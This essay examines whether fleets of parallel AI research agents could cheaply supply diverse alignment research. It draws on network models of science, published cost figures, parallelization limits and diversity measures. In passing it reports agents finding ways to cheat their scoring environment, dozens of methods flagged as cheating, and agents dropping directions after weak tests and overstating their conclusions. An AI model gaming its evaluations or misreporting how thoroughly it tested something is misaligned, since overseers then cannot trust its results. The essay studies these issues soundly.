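# Parallel AI research agents as a cheap source of diverse alignment research

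## Why diverse research costs time, and how agents might pay for it

AI alignment research is the attempt to build artificial intelligence systems that reliably pursue the aims people give them, and to find out whether a particular system does. The field is young, with several rival approaches and little evidence about which of them will work for systems more capable than today's. Because early results can mislead, there is reason to keep pursuing several approaches for a while, but this takes researchers' time away from the approach that turns out to be best. Developers now build AI systems that carry out research themselves. Many of these systems could work in parallel on different approaches while human researchers work on something else, which might avoid the tradeoff. Whether this would work depends partly on how well the systems do research and partly on an older question in the philosophy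 of science, how a community of researchers should divide its effort.

### The field, the agents and the clock

Alignment researchers cannot directly measure whether a powerful system would cause serious harm, because nobody can safely give it the chance and watch what it does. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the stand-ins they study instead: tests of honesty, probes that read a model's internal state, and "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. Somebody then has to judge how much a good result on a stand-in reveals about the real property. Alignment has many such "fuzzy" tasks, which depend on judgement that may be systematically wrong, unlike "crisp" tasks, which have a clear test of success.

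Weak-to-strong supervision is a typical problem. A weak model labels training data for a stronger one and makes mistakes, and the researcher tries to train the strong model so that it does not simply inherit them. This imitates people supervising machines more capable than themselves. Researchers can pursue several directions, each a family of related methods. In self-training, for instance, the strong model learns from its own answers, while in data filtering the researcher removes the labels that look least reliable. A group's exploratory diversity is how widely it spreads its effort over such directions.

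A research agent is an AI system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and interprets results over many steps with little human direction. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues built such agents on Claude, Anthropic's language model, and had a group of them work in parallel on weak-to-strong supervision. Each agent had its own sealed-off computing environment, where it could form a hypothesis, write the code, train a model, analyse the data and send its predictions to a server that returned a score. It could also read the other agents' posts on a shared forum and download their code. The humans chose the problem and how to score it, but did not prescribe an order of work.

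Bowkis and colleagues sketch how this may develop. At first, people set the targets, choose the directions and weigh the evidence, while agents optimise against given measures or generate tests. Later, agents propose the directions and even the measures, and people judge the output much as a funding body judges the work it funds.

Such help is worth having soon because time may be short. Researchers use "short timelines" to mean the expectation that AI systems will match or exceed human experts at most intellectual work within a few years. Forecasts range from a few years to several decades, and nobody has a method that settles the disagreement. If alignment researchers have thirty years, rival schools can work side by side until one stops making progress, as is usual in science, but if they have three, they may have time for only one serious attempt and will need to choose it carefully.

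### How a community agrees too early

Until 1954, two explanations of peptic ulcers coexisted, one blaming bacteria and the other excess acid. That year a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there. On the usual telling, his study led researchers to abandon the bacterial explanation for decades. But he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later established that *Helicobacter pylori* is the main cause of the disease, which won them a Nobel Prize in 2005. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) uses this history to show why a science needs to divide its labour. In this account, the field went wrong even though each researcher drew a sensible conclusion from a large, careful study. Later scholars have questioned whether Palmer's paper had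 so much influence, so the case is better as an illustration than as evidence.

The argument rests on a model from Zollman's 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, which applies an economic model by Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal to science. A group of scientists chooses between two methods. Everyone knows that the old one succeeds half the time. The new one succeeds slightly more or slightly less often, say with probability 0.501 or 0.499, and nobody knows which. The model runs in rounds, and each scientist starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new method is better.

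1. Each scientist uses the method she currently thinks better, which is the new one if her belief is above 0.5.
2. She tries it a fixed number of times, typically 1,000, and counts the successes.
3. She sees her own count and the counts of the colleagues to whom the network links her.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes's rule and chooses again.

A run ends when everyone is more than 99.99% sure of the new method, or when everyone uses the old one. Results from the old method carry no information about the new one, so once everyone has abandoned the new method, no further evidence can bring anyone back to it. This is an extreme case of monoculture, a state in which nearly all effort rests on the same methods or assumptions, so that one flaw affects all of it.

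A small example shows how a group gets there. Four medical researchers, A to D, believe with probabilities 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that a new treatment beats the old. It does, though they don't know that. C and D try the new treatment; A and B stay with the old one. A trial of the new treatment comes out badly with probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Suppose both trials come out badly and everyone hears of both. Bayes's rule multiplies each researcher's odds by 0.4/0.6 for each bad result. For D, the most optimistic of the four, that gives

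$$\frac{0.66}{0.34}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}\approx 0.86,$$

and odds of 0.86 correspond to a belief of 0.46. She gives up, and so does everyone else. Zollman works through this bad case; the last column below applies the same rule to two good results.

| Researcher | Belief at the start | Two bad results, shared | Two bad results, not shared | Two good results, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
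| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.81 |

The group that shares everything has a 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 probability of permanently abandoning the better treatment after a single round. If C and D keep their results to themselves, C still abandons it, but D's credence that it is better is still about 0.56, so she runs another trial. That trial has a 0.6 probability of a good result, which would return her credence to 0.66, and she would keep testing the treatment.

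Sharing can also help in the same example. Both trials go well with probability 0.36. When they do, full sharing raises even the sceptic A's confidence in the better treatment above one half, so the whole group adopts it at once. Without sharing, A and B would still be prescribing the old treatment.

The full simulations follow the same pattern. Zollman ran the model 10,000 times on each of several networks. In a cycle, the scientists form a ring and each sees two neighbours. In a complete graph, everyone sees everyone. A wheel is a cycle with one member linked to all the rest. Scientists in the cycle found the better method most often, followed by those in the wheel and then those in the complete graph. The order for speed was the reverse. He then tested every network of three to six scientists. Among those with six, density (the share of possible links that exist) predicted success better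 than any other common network property, and denser networks did worse.

Two results from the six-person networks help explain why sparse networks are more reliable. After a disappointing round for the new method, about four times as many people switched away from it in the complete network as in the most reliable one. And when only one person was still using the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it a round later. Unlucky results reach fewer people in a sparse network, but so do good ones, which is why sparse networks are slow. Zollman leaves open whether speed or reliability matters more, and notes that accepting slightly less reliability can sometimes make a network much faster.

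The later paper describes a second way to get the same benefit. Scientists with very firm initial beliefs also keep working on a rival method, because a run of bad results does not change their minds much, and they can do this while sharing everything. But Zollman found that the two remedies fail when combined, because scientists who are both stubborn and poorly informed stay divided indefinitely and never reach the truth as a group. A community needs transient diversity, which lasts long enough for rival approaches to get a proper test and then gives way to agreement.

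### Where the effect disappears

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations over a much wider range of settings and found that sparse networks have an advantage in only a small part of that range, so the simulations don't support a general rule that scientists should talk less. Zollman had given the new method a success rate of 0.501 against 0.5, a difference that is very hard to detect in data. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage in reliability over the complete network was below 2% when the new method's rate was 0.51, and zero from 0.525 upwards. The gap grew when each scientist collected fewer data per round and shrank in large groups, because a large group that pools its results is unlikely to be misled. With 100 scientists, the ring reached the right answer in every run and the complete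 network in 99.12% of them, but the ring needed 1,977 rounds on average while the complete network needed 20.

So restricting communication helps only on hard problems, where the difference between the methods is small, the data are few and the group is small. On easier ones, it just wastes time. Rosenstock and colleagues add that even on hard problems, a community has better options. It can demand more data before it drops a theory, or include people who keep testing the option that looks worse. They reran a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which scientists try the apparently inferior method with a fixed probability. When the problem was hard and the scientists explored a lot, the complete network did better than the ring. In every model they discuss, the group still needed transient diversity. Zollman's survey of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), likewise finds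 that whether more connections help depends on what the group is trying to learn.

Alignment looks hard in the relevant sense, since researchers work with stand-ins, and a small difference on a stand-in may be noise. A fleet of a hundred agents resembles the large group that is hard to fool only if the agents' results are independent, as the scientists' results are in the model. If all hundred agents make the same mistake, they do not supply a hundred pieces of evidence, and they are in a worse position than the simulation's hundred scientists.

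AI agents could make a slow, careful way of reaching agreement much more practical by shortening each round. If a round takes a month, the 1,977 rounds take about 165 years. If a round takes two hours, the most that a single training run needed in Wen and colleagues' set-up, they take about 165 days. Rounds in a toy model don't convert into laboratory time, so the second figure isn't a forecast.

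### Who works on the unlikely theory

Zollman's scientists run into difficulty because they always do what they think best. The philosopher Philip Kitcher had described this problem earlier, in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), using an imagined version of chemistry's break with phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off. *Research motivations and the division of cognitive labor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage. Just before noon on April 23, 1787, the evidence supports the phlogiston theory to degree 0.51 and Lavoisier's new chemistry to degree 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an experiment that reverses the two figures. If every chemist rationally follows the evidence, they all work on phlogiston in the morning and none do once the news has spread, even though the evidence has barely changed. When the odds are this close to even, a community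 would do better to keep some people on each theory, which means that some of them must work on the one they think less likely.

Kitcher argued that self-interest can lead scientists to work on a theory they think is less likely to be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one theory has a 60% chance of being right and 90 people working on it, while its rival has a 40% chance and 10 people. If credit goes to whoever succeeds first, and everyone on the right theory has an equal chance, a newcomer can expect roughly six times as much credit from the less likely theory. Ambition therefore spreads people across theories, whereas people who cared only about truth would tend to choose the likelier one. But in the project summary *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two assumptions in models of this kind and got qualitatively different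 behaviour. They doubt the models show that rewards produce the best division of labour.

Research agents mostly don't need a motive to work on an unfashionable method. A person can simply instruct them to, and Wen and colleagues did give each agent in one of their fleets its own direction. This is an advantage over human research, where a supervisor who assigns a student to a probable dead end uses up part of that student's career. But an instruction only sets the starting point, and two agents with different instructions may be doing the same thing a day later.

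### The argument in five premises

The case for using agents in this way runs as follows.

1. On a hard problem, a field should try several approaches before it settles on one.
2. A human field that is short of time cannot afford to do this.
3. Agents make another attempt cheap, in money and in calendar time.
4. The agents' attempts differ enough from one another to count as exploration.
5. When a minority of the attempts produces something good, the field will recognise it.

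If all five hold, a fleet of agents can supply the transient diversity that a short schedule would otherwise rule out, but some of the five are much better supported than others.

There is wide agreement on the need to try several approaches (premise 1). *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many otherwise unrelated mechanisms that help teams, from individual inertia to noisy communication, work by keeping more solutions in play while the group looks for agreement. The dispute is about how much diversity to maintain. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) points out that diversity does harm when it delays agreement on a theory that already works. On an easy problem, diversity may also bring little benefit.

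The claim that human researchers don't have time for diverse research (premise 2) depends on short timelines, so anyone who expects several more decades will reject it. Wen and colleagues offer separate support for it. They write that the field has far more exciting directions than people to pursue them, so every hour spent on a well-specified problem takes an hour away from vaguer and riskier ones. However, having too few researchers isn't quite the same problem as researchers agreeing too early. A small field might be spread over so many directions that none gets a fair test. Extra labour would help with either problem, but a thinly spread field would need several agents on each existing direction before it needed new directions.

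On cheapness (premise 3), Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. This is the easiest of the five claims to test for well-defined tasks with an automatic score. The doubt is about the work around the experiments, since someone has to pose the problem, build a score that the agents cannot cheat, and read the results. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to shift from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

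The claim that the attempts really differ (premise 4) is much more disputed. When Wen and colleagues gave a fleet of agents no separate directions, the agents soon converged on a few. Bowkis and colleagues argue more generally that agents' research may be more correlated than the work of different people, because the agents share weights, training processes and data. They could then all miss the same approach or error for the same reason, and adding more agents of the same kind would not help. On the other hand, Wen and colleagues report that their agents succeeded in many directions where the researchers had expected failure, sometimes with ideas they call "alien". Agents can evidently differ from their human supervisors, but this doesn't show that they differ from each other, which is what exploration depends on.

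Zollman's model assumes recognition (premise 5) from the start, so it can't support that premise. His scientists may begin with different beliefs, but they all agree on what a given result means and always give a good result they see its proper weight. For Wen and colleagues, the server that scored the agents' predictions played a similar role, but fuzzy tasks have no such server. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research as a hard-to-supervise task, which includes judging whether a direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. They also note that physicists long believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves, without evidence for it.

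The history of ulcers also includes a failure of this kind. Some diversity remained even after Palmer's study. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, by all reports very successfully. But he could not publish his results or persuade the Greek authorities to accept the treatment, and they eventually fined him for it.

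## What one more line of research costs

In 2026 Anthropic published cost figures for two experiments with parallel alignment agents. By either figure, another attempt looks very cheap next to a researcher's pay. But the figures cover different things, and neither includes the time people spend setting up the problem and judging the results.

### The published prices

The weak-to-strong experiment cost roughly $18,000. Wen and colleagues ran nine agents for five days, a total of 800 agent-hours, at about $22 per agent-hour. According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), this covers the tokens (the units of text that language model providers charge for) and the training of the models on which the agents tested their ideas. Those models were small, with half a billion and four billion parameters.

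A second experiment produced a much lower figure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Five agents spent up to 48 hours on each known failure, such as deception, looking for training methods that reduce it.

The $22 and $4 figures can't be compared directly because they cover different costs. The $22 includes training the target models, while the $4 covers only inference, the charge for running the agent's language model. Training in the $4 case took one graphics processor (GPU) about 30 minutes per method. The agents also ran on different versions of Claude and did different amounts of training per hour.

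Comparing $4 with $150 is fairer, since neither figure includes the compute for testing ideas. But the amount of work in an agent-hour varies, and its price depends heavily on how people run the agent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents $3,000 in inference credits and six days to write a research paper. Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 used about $1,000 and $1,200, or $7 to $9 an hour. A third run used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a mode that runs several agents at once. It used the whole $3,000 in just over two days, or about $60 an hour.

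Before the weak-to-strong agents started, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods as a baseline. Assuming eight-hour days and the $150 hourly rate from the other study, their time was worth $16,800, almost as much as the whole fleet of agents cost. On those assumptions, the agents didn't save money on this problem, but their best score was roughly four times the researchers'.

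### A budget for a hundred directions

Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents its own starting direction, so each direction cost $2,000 and took about 89 agent-hours. At that price, 100 directions would cost $200,000. Paying people $150 an hour for the same number of hours would cost $1.3 million, not including compute.

This assumes that every further direction costs as much as the average of the first nine, uses equally small models and relies on the same automatic score. The last assumption matters most, because building a score takes a lot of human work that the hourly prices leave out. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for every candidate benchmark, and needed at least four benchmarks for most failures. Wen and colleagues had to keep patching their environment as the agents found new ways to cheat. Once a score exists, even the hundredth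 direction can use it at little extra cost, but a direction on a different problem needs a new score and so costs much more.

There may also be fewer than 100 directions to fund. Wen and colleagues sorted all their agents' ideas into eleven families of methods, one of which was "other". If 100 agents were spread evenly over those families, each family would get about nine. The $200,000 would then pay for 100 starting points in eleven directions. That could still be worth the money, since a single agent may test a direction poorly.

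Someone also has to read the results. In the second experiment, fifty agents (five for each of ten failures) proposed 1,601 methods, or about 32 each. If a person spent one hour on each method, at $150 an hour, the review would cost about $240,000. If each of the 100 directions also yielded 32 methods, reviewing them all would cost more than twice as much as producing them.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
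|---|---|---|
| Agents and model training, 9 directions | Published total | $18,000 |
| Agents and model training, 100 directions | 100 × $2,000 | $200,000 |
| People working the same hours, without compute | 100 × 89 hours × $150 | $1.3 million |
| One hour's review of each of 1,601 methods | 1,601 × $150 | $240,000 |
| One hour's review of 32 methods per direction | 3,200 × $150 | $480,000 |
| One hour's review of the best 3 methods per direction | 300 × $150 | $45,000 |

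Only the first line is a published cost. The others are illustrations that extend published rates to cases nobody has run.

In practice, people would let the automatic score rank the methods and read only the best few, as in the last line. This is reasonable when the score is reliable. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and only one of those ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted. But a promising idea with a poor first score would never reach a human reader, and the purpose of pursuing several directions is to protect such ideas.

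An hour per method could be too much or too little. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and checking their agents' solutions than they would have needed to think of them. But expert judgement of research is inconsistent even when experts spend longer on it. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions. A careful funder would want a second reader for close cases, which would double the cost of reviewing them.

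### Why a hundred agents are not a hundred times as fast

With enough GPUs, 100 agents could each finish their 89 hours in the same five days that the nine took. A single agent would need about a year for the same total hours. Review is harder to speed up. At 40 hours a week, one person would need 80 weeks to read 3,200 methods. A team of 20 would need four weeks, and the agents would be idle for most of a month before the team finished.

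The agents' own work also speeds up less than their number suggests, because agents working at the same time repeat one another's work or need results that do not exist yet. This loss is the parallelization penalty. The economist Charles Jones gave it a simple form in a 1995 model of economic growth, in which *L* researchers working at once supply an effective effort of

$$E = L^{\lambda}, \qquad 0 < \lambda \le 1.$$

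If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the effective effort. If λ is below 1, effective effort less than doubles because researchers "step on one another's toes", for instance by making the same discovery twice. The table shows effective effort as a multiple of what one agent achieves alone.

| Agents | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 5.2 | 3 |
| 100 | 100 | 31.6 | 10 |
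| 1,000 | 1,000 | 178 | 31.6 |

Running 100 agents instead of nine costs eleven times as much, but it multiplies effective effort by only about six if λ is 0.75 and a little over three if λ is 0.5. If λ is 0.5, the 100 agents cost $200,000 and do as much work as ten agents would without a penalty, so each agent's worth of effort costs $20,000 instead of $2,000. That is more than one person's wages for the same hours, $13,300, although a team of 100 people would have its own penalty.

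Neither value of λ is an estimate for research agents. To get one, the economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period and observing when extra agents start to duplicate work. The fixed period matters because progress also slows as a problem gets harder, and a longer-running experiment would mix up that slowdown with the effect of duplication.

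Trammell also thinks the standard formula overstates how much extra researchers can speed up progress. With any constant λ above zero, it implies that enough researchers can make progress as fast as one likes. His counterexample is a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. In his model, extra researchers help only up to a limit, which depends on the tools for dividing up work and combining the results. Agents would still face a limit, but it should start higher than it does for people, since new copies can begin with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and logs.

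The same limit applies when thousands of agents are used to try to compress months of research into hours. If one training run takes up to two hours, only two or three runs fit in sequence in an afternoon. A thousand agents could try a thousand ideas in that time, but they could learn from the results only two or three times.

The penalty matters less for breadth than for speed. Two agents working on different directions are less likely to repeat each other's work than two working on the same one, so agents should lose less to duplication if they stay on different directions. Wen and colleagues' agents did not do so without separate starting directions. And if the most promising directions are taken first, the hundredth direction will probably be worse than the tenth even when no agent duplicates another's work.

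### Research that has to happen in order

Nate Soares, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a good deal of alignment research has to be done in sequence. In *A note about differential technological development* he supposes that solving the problem takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel by 180 people working for five years each. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, which adding people can't shorten. If powerful AI is 26 years away, the field has one year to spare. Research that brings AI forward by two years is then fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work, because the chains still take 25 years.

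The numbers are invented, but Soares gives examples of both kinds of work. He considers studying how an existing AI system behaves mostly parallel, since many people can make observations at once, and developing the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals mostly serial. In the worst case, he writes, a field has to wait for a new generation that grew up with a half-finished theory, knows it well and is young enough to see the problem in a new way. He sees this pattern in the history of mathematical analysis and quantum physics.

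One reader of the essay objected that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering can absorb many more people, as rapid technical progress in wartime shows. The reply was that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that large numbers of engineers become useful only once somebody has worked out what to build. Another objection was that nobody knows in advance which serial work is worth doing, and that parallel research may be the way to find out.

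That last point gives agents a role even if Soares is right about the chains. Suppose each of three theoretical programmes takes 25 years and has a 30% chance of being the right one, independently of the others. Pursuing all three raises the chance of success from 30% to 66%. The answer comes no sooner, but diversity is especially valuable here because there is no time to start again if a single programme fails after 25 years.

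Agents may also shorten the chains themselves. Suppose that 20 of the 25 years are spent reading, thinking and training new people, and the other five on experiments that can't be sped up. Agents that did the first part ten times as fast would shorten the chain to 2 + 5 = 7 years, but agents that did it a hundred times as fast would shorten it only to 5.2 years, because the experiments would still take five. The gain therefore depends on how much of each step is slow human work, and for alignment theory that share could be very large.

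It's less clear that agents can replace Soares's new generation. Agents don't need years of education, as Trammell notes, but the new generation matters because its members see the problem differently, and a thousand copies of one model have all had the same training. Agents seem more likely to help with steps that take long because people work slowly than with steps that need a new way of thinking. No experiment has yet tested either case over a period close to the relevant length.

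### When each attempt is expensive

The published prices come from short tests. With half an hour of training per method, five agents could try about 160 methods in two days. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only after a system has worked on a task for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. An agent that waits three days for each result gets ten results a month, however low its hourly price. Chen and colleagues worry that such slow feedback will make alignment improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Their suggested remedies include training a model to predict whether an idea will work before anyone runs it, stopping weak runs early, and finding short tests that predict the outcome of long ones.

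Larger models raise the cost too. In two further runs, on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues gave twelve agents a week each, with eight H100 GPUs per agent. Each run reserved 16,128 GPU-hours. The agents submitted 341 trained models in the first run, one for every 47 GPU-hours, and produced 227 scored models in the second, one for every 71. Assuming $3 per GPU-hour and the same $4 per agent-hour for inference, an attempt cost about $165 in the first run and $250 in the second, compared with about $7.50 in the small-model experiment. These figures exclude scoring, which took 548 test conversations per submission in the larger runs.

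A large AI company can easily afford $250 an attempt. Getting 96 H100s for a week may be harder for a university group, and inside a company the same GPUs could be used to train the next product. Much of a run may also bring no improvement. On the larger model, the best method appeared 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 later submissions beat it, though nobody could have known that in advance.

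The test closest to a current commercial model used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, tried over 50 ways of improving the Opus model's alignment in 60 hours. To keep attempts quick and cheap, the researchers let the agent change the training data but not the training method. This ruled out most of the approaches the small-model agents had been free to explore.

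Tight limits on compute and time per attempt can narrow the search even without such a rule. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes, was rare among the 1,601 methods, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to the limit of one GPU and half an hour. In the weak-to-strong experiment, directions that used reinforcement learning mostly failed, and Wen and colleagues suspect that the small models were not capable enough for them. A fleet that runs only small, quick tests could abandon a sound direction because of a poor test, as happened with Palmer and the ulcer bacteria.

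Cheap tests can also make a method look more effective than it is. When Anthropic tried one of the fleet's best weak-to-strong methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The trial was simple and covered only one idea, so it provides little evidence about the others. Still, a budget for 100 cheap directions should include money for larger tests of those that succeed, and perhaps of a few that seem to fail.

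### Finished work that nobody can use

All these calculations count an attempt as useful once an agent has completed it. Kirgis and colleagues tested that assumption on problems without an automatic score. They gave an Opus 4.8 agent the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, then asked researchers who had written the original paper to grade the agent's version as they would a conference submission. One question was whether researchers can break down a language model's personality into traits and adjust each one separately. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a certain kind of prediction model has become less accurate on new data.

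The agents handled all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The graders gave those papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They still saw some value in the work, because the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas and a few minor findings interested them. An agent might therefore be useful for taking a first look at a research direction, even when its paper is not worth publishing.

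More money would probably not have helped, since both agents left over half of their inference credits unspent. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried several ways of building the detector, saw them fail in small tests, and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of that kind could beat simpler ones. Its grader called this step "a huge leap". This is a serious problem for the proposal to use agents as a source of diverse research, because a direction needs a proper test before the field drops it, and these agents gave up early even though they had the budget for one. If they had posted their conclusions on a forum shared with a fleet of agents, they might have discouraged the others from pursuing the same directions.

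Judging the papers also took experts days, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two. Two eight-hour days at $150 an hour would cost $2,400, about twice what either agent spent on inference. Automatic review is far cheaper, and one of the tools the agents used cost $60 a paper. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later raised, and the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. But both papers were bad, so we can't tell from this experiment whether these reviewers would recognise a good one. They would need to do that to find one excellent result among a hundred poor ones from a fleet of agents.

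The study has clear limits. It covers two questions, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the lead researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The run with GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the two questions and failed in similar ways, so the failures are not specific to one model. Stronger models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. They could not include Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Researchers outside the large companies can buy agents cheaply by the hour, but the companies decide which agents to sell and what those agents will do.

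## How to measure the diversity of a group of agents

Another attempt widens a fleet's search only if it differs from the attempts the fleet has already made. Agents can use different methods. Their attempts can also have different chances of success, so that some work where others fail. Finally, agents can make different errors, so that comparing their results exposes the mistakes. A fleet can be diverse in one of these respects and uniform in the others, and most measures cover only the methods.

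### Ideas, outcomes and errors

Agents can differ in their ideas, their errors or their chances of success, and a difference in one doesn't guarantee a difference in the others. Suppose nine agents work on weak-to-strong supervision. If each uses a different family of methods but all test their work against the same flawed answer key, they share an error despite their different ideas. If all nine use self-training with different settings, and two of the settings work, their chances of success differ although the idea is the same. Nine different methods may also all fail because each needs a larger model than the agents can train. If the agents all program the same method and each introduces a different bug, they make nine different errors, which anyone can find by comparing the results.

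In a recent materials science experiment, sessions of the same AI model came up with different ideas but made the same error. Kim (2026), in *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, gave sixteen separate sessions of one Claude model a database of 12,499 metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that can hold gas. Each session had up to a week to find the best one for storing methane and had no information about the others. The sessions took four broad approaches: some trained a model to predict which structures were worth simulating, some ran quick, rough simulations of as many as possible, some worked through the structures one after another, and some used the database as a starting point for designing new ones. They reported screening between 106 and 5,006 structures each.

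The results were much more alike than the methods. Eleven sessions reported the same copper-based material, which also came first among the valid entries in Kim's reference calculation. But fifteen of the sixteen sessions named another entry as the best overall, and that entry was invalid. The people who prepared the database had removed some charged molecules from the crystal along with the solvent, and the simulation treated the resulting gap as room for methane. Because the mistake was in the file, repeating the simulation gave the same number every time.

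Kim concludes that agreement between repeated sessions shows only that a result is stable for one model and one way of working, and doesn't count as independent confirmation. If three of the sixteen sessions are picked at random, there is a 98% chance that at least one reported the good material, but most of the three are certain to have named the invalid one.

### Counting families of methods

The simplest way to measure the spread of ideas is to sort them into families and see how evenly the agents are distributed. If there are *k* families and a share $p_i$ of the agents is working in family *i*, the Shannon entropy in bits is

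$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when every agent is in one family and highest, at $\log_2 k$, when the agents are spread evenly over all $k$ families. The effective number of directions, $2^H$, is easier to picture than bits. It is the number of equally used directions that would give the same entropy.

Suppose six of nine agents use self-training, two use distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and one filters the data. Then

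$$H = \tfrac{6}{9}\log_2\tfrac{9}{6} + \tfrac{2}{9}\log_2\tfrac{9}{2} + \tfrac{1}{9}\log_2 9 \approx 0.39 + 0.48 + 0.35 = 1.22 \text{ bits},$$

and $2^{1.22}$ is about 2.3. The fleet is using three families, but it is so concentrated in one of them that it has the diversity of 2.3 equal ones. If all nine agents were in separate families, the entropy would be 3.17 bits and the effective number nine.

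Ecologists have long used a set of effective numbers, called Hill numbers, to describe how many species live in a place. These numbers differ in how much weight they give to rare species. For the fleet above, the plain count of families is 3, the entropy version gives 2.3, and a version that gives rare families still less weight gives 2.0. The plain count is better for checking whether any agent is still working on an unpopular direction. In Zollman's model, such work keeps a better method from disappearing. The entropy version better reflects where most of the effort is going.

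Entropy can be low by chance, even when agents haven't influenced one another and don't share a preference. If nine agents each picked one of eleven families at random, some would pick the same one. On average they would cover about 6.3 families and have an entropy of about 2.5 bits, equivalent to fewer than six effective directions. For a real fleet of nine, 2.5 bits is therefore a better baseline than the maximum of 3.17, which even independent agents would rarely reach.

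Measured diversity also depends on the time period used. Wen and colleagues calculated entropy across the agents active at each moment. Chen and colleagues used a sliding window of successive methods. In their main analysis the window held 41 methods, or about eight from each of five agents. If all the agents moved together from one family of methods to the next, they would have no diversity at any moment but would look diverse over a long enough window. When the goal is to keep rival approaches alive, measuring at each moment is more informative, because it shows whether any agent is still testing a second method while the rest pursue the first.

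Chen and colleagues studied failures with seven to ten families each, so they also divided the entropy by its maximum, $\log_2 k$, to get a figure between 0 and 1 called evenness. This makes different problems easier to compare, but evenness depends on how many families are listed. The fleet with 1.22 bits has an evenness of 0.44 with seven families listed and 0.35 with eleven.

Entropy also doesn't measure how different the families are from each other. For example, a researcher might remove the labels the weak model is unsure about, give them less weight, or save them until late in training. Wen and colleagues' list puts these methods in separate families (data filtering, confidence weighting and curriculum), so three agents using one each would count as three directions. But all three methods rely on the weak model's confidence, so they would all suffer if the weak model were often confidently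 wrong.

Entropy also does not measure how thoroughly an agent tested its idea. While an agent is working on a direction, it counts the same whether it will drop that direction after one poor trial or spend a week on it.

### Measuring distance between ideas

Embeddings avoid the need for a list of families. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity, with 1 meaning the same direction. The most common measure of diversity takes every pair of ideas in the group and averages the distance between them:

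$$\bar d = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(v_i,v_j)\bigr),$$

where *n* is the number of ideas and $v_i$ is the vector for idea *i*. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, call this exploration breadth and apply it to 219,655 machine-generated ideas, with each idea's distance from the centre of its group as a check.

Averaging similarity over all pairs can hide duplicates. In a small pilot study for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model suggest one research direction to each of 24 AI researchers. The average similarity between suggestions was only 0.316, yet two pairs of suggestions were nearly identical. Since 24 suggestions make 276 pairs, raising the similarity of one pair from 0.3 to 0.9 raises the average by only about 0.002.

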